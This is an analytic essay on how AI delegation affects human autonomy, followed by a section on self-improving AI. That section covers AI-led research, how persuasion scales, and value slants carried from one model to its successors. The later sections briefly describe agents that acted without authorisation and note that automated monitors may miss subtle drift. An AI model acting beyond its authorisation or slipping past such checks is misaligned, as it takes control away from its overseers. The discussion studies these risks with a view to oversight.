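The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed an account in which autonomy depends on how people regard their own motives. Someone addicted to a drug may want to take it and also wish she didn't want to. If she takes it anyway, she acts on a motive she rejects. On this account, a person is autonomous when she would endorse her motives after reflecting on them. Dworkin added that the reflection must be her own, so her endorsement doesn't count if someone manipulated her into it.

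A person who follows an assistant's advice every day could be autonomous by this standard. She might have decided she doesn't care what she has for dinner and would rather think about her work. Lila, an American in Beacock and colleagues' study of daily users, is a harder case because she relied on the assistant from a motive she didn't endorse. She kept revising emails with ChatGPT, then berated herself for wasting time. She believed its version would always be better than hers, but also thought she shouldn't believe this.

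Feminist philosophers did much to develop a relational account, in which autonomy also depends on a person's relationships and circumstances. To be autonomous, a person needs real alternatives, other people who take her judgement seriously, and enough independence to disagree with those she relies on. The daily user's autonomy therefore depends partly on who else she can ask and what would happen if she stopped following the advice.

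The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Angela, another American in the study, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her "nutritionist", her "advisor" and her "big sister", and said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired.

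Angela seems to endorse her reliance, so she looks autonomous on Frankfurt's account, unless flattery produced the endorsement. Her case is mixed on the relational account, because she had escaped two people who may have limited her choices but now depended heavily on an adviser that a company could change or withdraw without asking her. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends, used AI mainly for paperwork, lesson planning and looking things up, which raises little concern on either account.

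### The argument from delegation

The argument that machine autonomy reduces human agency has two premises. The first is that people no longer make the decisions they hand over to machines. The second is that people who stop making decisions lose either the ability to make them or other people's acceptance of their right to do so. If both premises are true, people will have less agency as machines take over more decisions.

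Satellite navigation is a poor example for the argument that machine autonomy reduces human agency. A driver who follows it lets it choose the route, but she still chooses where to go, and she can reach places she could never have found without it. Losing the skill of navigating by the stars matters if the signal fails at sea, so sailors have reason to keep a backup. The loss of agency would be much greater if the software also chose the destination.

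A patient who trusts a surgeon hands over decisions that are far more serious. She decides whether to have the operation and leaves the surgeon to decide where to cut. She can't lose the ability to operate on herself, because she never had it. The surgeon also needs her consent, and she can ask for a second opinion or complain or sue if the operation goes badly. Her trust is reasonable largely because other surgeons can recognise bad work and stop a colleague from practising.

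In both cases, the person keeps the decision she cares about most, but a manager who approves hundreds of agent actions a day may not. If she has an hour to approve 400 actions, such as refunds, orders and replies to customers, she has nine seconds for each. She formally makes every decision, and her company will blame her if one goes wrong, but in practice the agents make nearly all of them. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues said that AI tools are accurate often enough that people gradually stop being suspicious.

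The manager is an approver on the scale, one step below the highest level of machine autonomy, but she has little more control than an observer. The scale describes the role a product gives its user, and whether she can perform that role depends on her workload. If only ten of the 400 actions were hard to undo, she could let the agents handle the rest and spend six minutes on each of those ten. She would then make more of the decisions herself, even though she approved fewer actions. But somebody has to sort the actions first, and if the agents do it, a mistake could keep her from seeing the one she most needed to review.

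Osmani (2026) similarly advises software engineers, in the blog post *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, to ask how much autonomy each task deserves and what checks would justify it, and to use low autonomy to limit risk and make work easier to reverse. He also lists agents that approve other agents' work among the methods now coming into use. A second agent could check all 400 actions thoroughly and might catch more mistakes than the manager does, but it would not give any decisions back to her.

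The argument that machine autonomy reduces human agency is most convincing when a whole profession delegates at once. If one law firm lets AI check its leases, its lawyers may get worse at checking them, as may have happened to doctors who used AI in endoscopies. Clients can still go to another firm, and lawyers elsewhere can notice the first firm's mistakes. If every firm lets AI check its leases, new lawyers never learn how. Twenty years later, nobody can tell whether the AI does it well, and clients have little reason to accept a lawyer's opinion over the AI's.

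The cases show that handing over decisions doesn't reduce agency by a fixed amount. People can choose a goal and let a machine decide how to reach it, and machines also make decisions that nobody had time to make before, such as which of 3,000 flats to rule out overnight. The premise about losing ability or standing is weak for one driver or patient but much stronger for a profession, because the driver and the patient depend on other people who still have the skill, and a profession that lost it would have nobody left to depend on.

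### When delegation is an exercise of agency

People who defend delegation can reply that choosing a good delegate is itself a decision. A woman who hires an accountant to do her taxes is using her agency, and the time she saves may let her do more than a calculator would have. On this view, delegation preserves her agency if she knows roughly what she is handing over and how reliable the delegate is, can take the task back, and can dispute decisions with someone who has to listen and has the power to change them.

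Reversibility can't be an absolute requirement, because the surgeon's patient can't have her appendix put back. It is better to treat the conditions as partly interchangeable. The harder a decision is to undo, the more a person needs to know beforehand, and the more she needs someone to answer to her afterwards. By that standard, an agent can choose a playlist without explanation, but before signing a two-year lease it should show its user the terms and the flats it rejected.

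Meeting the conditions for each person may still not protect everyone. Suppose it costs a law firm £20,000 to train a junior lawyer to check leases by hand. Her skill is worth £60,000 to the profession, because she can catch errors, train others and testify when an AI gets something wrong. But she will probably move to another firm, so the firm that trains her expects to gain only £15,000. It would lose £5,000 by training her, so it lets the AI do the work. If every firm does the same, the profession loses a net £40,000 for each lawyer it doesn't train.

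Every firm in this example could be well informed and free to change its mind. But a firm can reverse its choice only while there are experienced lawyers to hire, and no single firm can keep them in the profession. Cars can have a similar effect on a town. Anyone may go back to walking, but if most people drive to a supermarket, the local shop closes and nobody can walk there for groceries. The same reasoning supports the larger fear that people could lose influence over institutions through a series of sensible decisions.

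A profession can meet the conditions collectively if it acts early enough. The legal profession, for example, could require lawyers to check some leases without AI every month, share the cost of training juniors, and keep a group who regularly test the software. Professions already impose training that individual firms would rather not pay for. But a firm in a country without such rules could charge less, so these rules depend on clients, courts or governments refusing to accept work that nobody can check.

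### Whether technology follows its own course

Whether people can make and enforce such rules is part of an older dispute about technology. Technological determinists think technologies develop mainly by their own logic, usually the search for efficiency, and that societies adapt to the results. Their opponents think people shape technology through laws, money, habits and arguments about its purpose. A determinist would expect agents to gain autonomy wherever it makes them faster or cheaper, regardless of what their users or developers prefer.

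History provides examples for both sides. Faster technology doesn't always replace slower technology. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time today's airliners take, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement, partly because it was so expensive to run. But few modern economies have managed without electricity, and a country that tried would soon have struggled to compete or defend itself. Newman's history of the attention business also supports the social side, since American courts and regulators made choices that helped the business grow.

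Elsa, a German actor and writer in the study by Beacock and colleagues, felt powerless over AI's effect on society. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen." She was probably right that she couldn't stop it alone, but a union, a parliament or several governments together might be able to. Competition can make a technology feel inevitable to each person even when those who can change the rules for all the competitors could still alter its course.

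The dispute is also partly about timing. An office that has used agents for a month can go back to its old procedures, but after ten years it may have redesigned its software, dismissed the people who knew how to do the work, and promised customers answers within minutes. One of the experts who commented for Saeri and colleagues compared releasing millions of agents to releasing an invasive species, because people might come to depend on the agents too much to turn them off. If this expert is right, Collingridge's warning about technologies that become hard to control by the time their harms are obvious applies to agents.

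### Feeling more capable

People's reasons for handing over decisions also matter. Long-standing theories of trust in machines hold that people rely on a machine more when it works well and less after it fails. Beacock and colleagues found that these theories did not describe the daily AI users they studied well. Participants mostly judged AI by how it affected their sense of what they could do, and kept using it if they valued that effect. The researchers think this perceived gain in agency may now partly replace trust as a reason for relying on AI.

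Four participants in each country had a friend or relative join an extra interview, so the researchers could compare what the participants said about themselves with what that person had noticed.

Charmaine, in Singapore, used AI to write emails and prepare for meetings, and credited it with her higher pay and greater respect from male colleagues. People's confidence in their own judgement seemed to affect how they responded when AI failed. Teddy, an American salesman, switched to DeepSeek as soon as ChatGPT got stuck, while Lila blamed herself. Isaac, who worked in Singapore's semiconductor industry, already felt in control of his life and reported no gain in agency from AI.

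People who choose how much to delegate by how capable they feel may delegate without being well informed. Charmaine's raise is some evidence that AI helped her, though she might have got it anyway. But someone can feel more capable without knowing how often her assistant is wrong. Teddy came closer to informed delegation because he also weighed how likely an answer was to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, though he could do so partly because he was confident enough to walk away.

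Participants generally didn't feel that AI gave them more influence over government, the labour market or technology itself. Social scientists often assume that people who use their agency also gradually change the institutions around them. Beacock and colleagues think AI may break that link, so that someone can write a better job application without gaining any more say over who gets hired or why. Critics of delegation worry about this combination of individual gain and collective loss, but the study recorded only how people felt about their influence.

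The study ran from April to July 2025, before agents were widespread, so the participants mainly used chatbots. They received advice and usually acted on it themselves, so the results may not apply to people who let agents act for them. Someone whose agent finishes a task overnight might feel even more capable, or she might feel that she had no part in the work.

### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the next five years, rating only those they knew about. One was loss of human agency and autonomy, in which 127 said they had expertise. This risk covers people delegating key decisions to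 AI and AI making decisions that diminish human control, which could leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled".

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

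| Measure | All 24 risks | Loss of human agency |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity without new measures, from 1 to 5 | The top five scored 3.44 to 3.49 | Outside the top five |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with practical measures | Above 5% for all, and above 10% for five | Between 5% and 10% |
| Share of experts naming it among their three greatest concerns | 21.6% to 26.8% for the five most common choices | Outside the top five |

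The experts expected practical measures to reduce the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. They evidently didn't think AI's effects were fixed in advance, but didn't expect modest measures to remove the danger.

A 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is very high, and there are reasons to doubt it. The experts specialise in AI risks and have no track record as forecasters. People who study a danger often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled general forecasters do. Those most worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

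The scale also fits this risk badly because it covers ten kinds of harm, including death, financial loss, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy, but not the loss of agency itself. If a hundred million people let agents run their lives and were content with the results, the scale might record almost no harm, though it would record a catastrophe if a failure of those agents cost $100 billion. This may help explain why overreliance on AI, a closely related risk, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity.

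The experts seem to have imagined quite different futures. One expected more suicides as people came to depend on AI for emotional support. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, because cheap precautions seldom address the failures that gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values could cause. A third worried that if people delegated key decisions to tools from two companies, those companies' owners would gain the influence that everyone else lost.

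The experts also disagreed about who should prevent the loss. The one who gave the 10% estimate held users primarily responsible and thought practical measures depended on users knowing about AI and thinking critically when they delegate. Another held developers primarily responsible, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep and are set before anyone uses the product. For most of the 24 risks, the panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and governments. That seems right here too, because users who delegate too much could lose the critical thinking they need when they delegate.

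## Whether self-improving AI would extend this influence

The companies that build AI delegate work to it too, including a growing share of the research behind their next models. If this makes AI improve faster, its influence on people may also grow faster. That depends on whether the improved abilities are ones that affect people, and on limits that faster research can't remove, such as the number of hours in a day.

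### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

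Claude is better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. In one test, models speed up the code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic also examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model, shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

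Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

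In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked, while people still set priorities and decided whether to release models. In the November edition, it reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of that increase may have come from researchers delegating different tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

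METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

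These estimates are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that the main index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also can't verify much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing this evidence might help other developers go faster.

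Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI performs much worse on real research tasks inside companies than benchmarks and influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. AI could still speed up research a lot, because an assistant that often needs help can save its user a lot of time.

### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. A new tool can speed up research once without causing further acceleration in later years.

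Their basic model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. Let *a* be the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of further improvements, *b* the effect of AI capability on that pace, and *c* the effect of efficiency on capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

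*a* + *bc* > 1.

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. If AI becomes more useful for research and *b* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and growth accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI would reach this threshold if each extra point on a common capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, though it seems to be rising. METR's later finding is consistent with this, since research can speed up for a while without passing the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation.

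Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress might not make AI much more influential. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. AI could improve quickly at making code run faster, because a test shows within minutes whether a change worked. It would probably improve more slowly at advising people on whether to leave a partner, because it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good.

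### Better persuasion and advice

Self-improvement could extend AI's influence by making systems better at persuading and advising people, by helping companies produce and test content faster, or by letting AI help shape its successors' values.

The persuasion experiments allow a rough estimate of the first effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. Three tenfold increases, or a thousandfold increase overall, would therefore add about 4.8 points. Better algorithms might have the same effect as more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year for the first stage of training, or tenfold a year for the whole process.

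| Growth in efficiency per year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 1.5 years |

On these assumptions, faster research brings the same 4.8 points sooner but doesn't make the gain from a thousandfold increase any larger.

The estimate could be too high. Among models that companies had post-trained, a tenfold increase in scale added 0.32 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about one point, with an interval from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 5.6. The rating scale also stops at 100, so someone who already rates a policy at 97 can't move up another 4.8 points.

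Reading speed could also limit the effect. If each extra factual claim adds 0.3 points, a gain of 4.8 points requires 16 more claims, for a total of 53 instead of 37. In a 14-minute conversation, the reader would have to take in a new claim every 16 seconds.

The estimate could also be too low. The two versions of GPT-4o that researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, nearly three-quarters of the predicted gain from a thousandfold increase. If AI researchers found several post-training improvements like that, persuasiveness could rise much faster than the line predicts. The line is also based on models from 2025 or earlier that argued by text in single conversations. A system that speaks to someone every day and remembers the previous year might not follow it.

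AI could also gain influence by giving better advice, even if its arguments became no more persuasive. People have good reason to follow an adviser who is usually right, so some of this extra influence would leave them better off.

### Faster production and testing

AI that speeds up research can also speed up the design of apps, videos and advertisements. A company could have agents write hundreds of versions of a feed, test them on users and keep the most successful.

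The number of users a company has limits how many useful tests it can run. Detecting an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found takes about 21,500 people in each group. A platform with 100 million users could fill more than 4,600 such groups at once, while one with 100,000 could fill only four. Faster product development would therefore most help the companies that already have the largest audiences.

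Self-improving AI would also favour effects that appear quickly. A company can count clicks within an hour, but it has to wait a month to ask whether people regret the time they spent. If agents make new versions almost free, the company could run many more one-hour tests, but each one-month test would still take a month. Its products might then become better at holding attention without becoming any better for users. This is an inference, and a company could prevent it by releasing only versions that had passed the slower test.

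Anthropic warns that more automated AI development could allow influence operations to tailor manipulation to each individual at a scale no human team could match. So far, though, personalising arguments has made them only slightly more persuasive, and producing more content doesn't guarantee an audience, as the AI songs on Deezer show.

Influence might also help pay for self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys computing power for the next generation. An assistant that holds people's attention and sells advertising could add to that revenue. This could give a company a reason to make its products more engaging even if its main aim was to build better AI.

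### Limits that faster research doesn't remove

Anthropic acknowledges that some things can't happen at the speed of computers. It argues that more intelligence can't bring an election forward or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend".

People also can't give AI more hours than they have, but a companion could talk to someone while she cooks and commutes. An agent that rejects 37 of 40 flats overnight influences which flat she chooses without taking any of her time, so the limit restricts feeds and chatbots more than agents.

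People can't read much faster than they do now, but a better AI system might need fewer words to persuade them. Coached debaters were as persuasive as an AI limited to roughly human speed, even though they made less than half as many claims. If AI learned to choose claims that well, it could become more persuasive without writing more. Speech or video might help too. The experiments don't show how much more persuasive AI could become.

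Finding out what persuades people requires testing messages on them, unless language models can stand in for them. Hackenburg and colleagues used a simple stand-in of this kind, a reward model that chose persuasive replies, but it made models that companies had already post-trained only a little more persuasive.

More elaborate simulations can mislead. The simulated people in the lock-in experiment may have been much easier to sway than real ones. AI judges also match human ratings less well when people disagree, which is often when a persuader most needs an accurate prediction.

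A faster search doesn't fully make up for a poor simulation. Suppose the real effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The table shows how far above average the chosen reply's effect would be, depending on how closely the simulated user's reactions match real people's.

| Replies tried on the simulated user | Gain if predictions and real effects have a correlation of 0.5 | Gain if predictions are perfect |
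|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 points | 9.7 points |

With 1,000 replies, perfect predictions would add more than trying a thousand times as many replies. Developers would probably need data from real people to improve predictions, but large companies have plenty. One per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people. Needing human subjects therefore does little to limit what such a company can learn about immediate reactions, though it still has to wait to see long-term ones.

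People may carry over their trust in one AI model to its successor. When a new model replaces the one behind ChatGPT, the product keeps its name and often its memory of the user. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for a year might trust the new model because of advice the old one gave. Distrust could also carry over if an earlier model was involved in a scandal.

A persuasive system also needs access to an audience. Companies can buy access, as Google has from Apple, and the makers of popular assistants already have it. But other companies control many of the places where people encounter AI-generated work. Deezer can keep AI songs out of its recommendations no matter how good they become, as long as it can detect them and its subscribers don't leave to hear them elsewhere.

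### AI's part in what its successors value

AI could affect its successors' values most directly during post-training. At OpenAI, people still seem to supply the main ideas for this stage. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that post-training researchers credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but that researchers on the successor's first stage of training developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

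This evidence is self-reported and covers only the ideas researchers thought worth naming. Developers also use models to write training examples and score answers, which involves many smaller choices. A slant could enter through those choices without anyone proposing it.

Suppose a model that scores answers about planning disputes gives slightly higher scores to those that favour development. The next model, trained on those scores, recommends development in 52% of evenly balanced cases instead of 50%, a slant of two points, and then scores answers for its own successor. If each model's slant is *k* times its predecessor's, the slant after *n* further generations is 2*kⁿ* points. Over ten further generations, the slant almost disappears if *k* is 0.5 but grows to about 12 points if *k* is 1.2. It could grow like this if training keeps selecting the highest-scoring answers and the scoring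 model rates the most slanted ones highest.

A company could miss such a change if it compares each model only with the previous one. Suppose it rejects any model whose slant differs from its predecessor's by more than three points. If the slant grows by two points per generation, every model passes, yet the tenth is 20 points from the original. Comparing each model with the same standard, written by people, would reveal the problem in the second generation, when the difference reaches four points.

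These numbers are invented, and the evidence that slants build up in this way is indirect. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, but this is a forecast. The spread of the "Sydney" persona is weak evidence too, because people publicised it.

AI might also help people find and correct slants. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 total hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The problem also had known correct answers,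 which planning disputes usually don't have.

People can check only a small part of what so many agents do. Mint reports that a system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases reach a person. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, a concern after several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted without authorisation. It might not detect a small change in how models weigh forests against jobs.

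### Less time to respond

Faster progress could extend AI's influence even if each conversation had no more effect than it does now, because people would have less time to study and respond to each new system. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* similarly argues that each faster generation leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

Research on influence already lags behind the technology. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in 2023 and published it in 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues waited a median of ten months to see how long persuasion lasted. At Anthropic's current pace, ten months bring as much progress as 20 months used to. By the time researchers measure the effects of using an assistant for a year, its developer may have replaced that assistant several times.

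Governments and companies could respond by slowing down. Anthropic supports having the option to pause development if other leading companies pause too and everyone can verify it. A narrower restriction may shift work to other models. When OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on that model fell by 59% in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

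### What each view expects

People who think AI's influence will grow until humans are no longer in control have the most reason to worry that self-improvement will turn a gradual process into one too fast for institutions to follow, and that biases will pass from one model to the next. Those who expect the influence to stay bounded can accept METR's finding of acceleration without changing their view if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, many of the limits lie outside the AI systems. Others think the outcome depends on design and incentives, including what companies reward and how they test each new generation of models.

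The following signs could help tell these views apart. They are inferences from the three arguments, and few people who hold these views have made such specific predictions.

| What to measure | Influence grows until people no longer steer | Influence stays bounded | Design and incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect of successive models when people have the same short time to read | Keeps rising with each generation | Levels off | Differs more between companies than between generations |
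| Decisions that people hand over to AI | Increase with each generation, and people rarely take them back | Increase slowly, with important decisions staying in human hands | Change when companies alter prices, defaults or approval steps |
| Slants in successive models, compared with a fixed standard | Grow as AI does more of the post-training | Have little effect on what users believe | Grow mainly at companies that don't test for them |
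| Time between a new model's release and an effective response to its harms | Gets longer relative to the time between models | Stays short enough for people to adapt | Depends on what the law or large customers require |

Researchers could start by measuring how persuasive each major model is, testing them all on the same issues and limiting the time people get to read the replies. They could measure the models' slants almost as easily, but only if companies kept old models available for comparison and disclosed how much of the post-training was done by AI.
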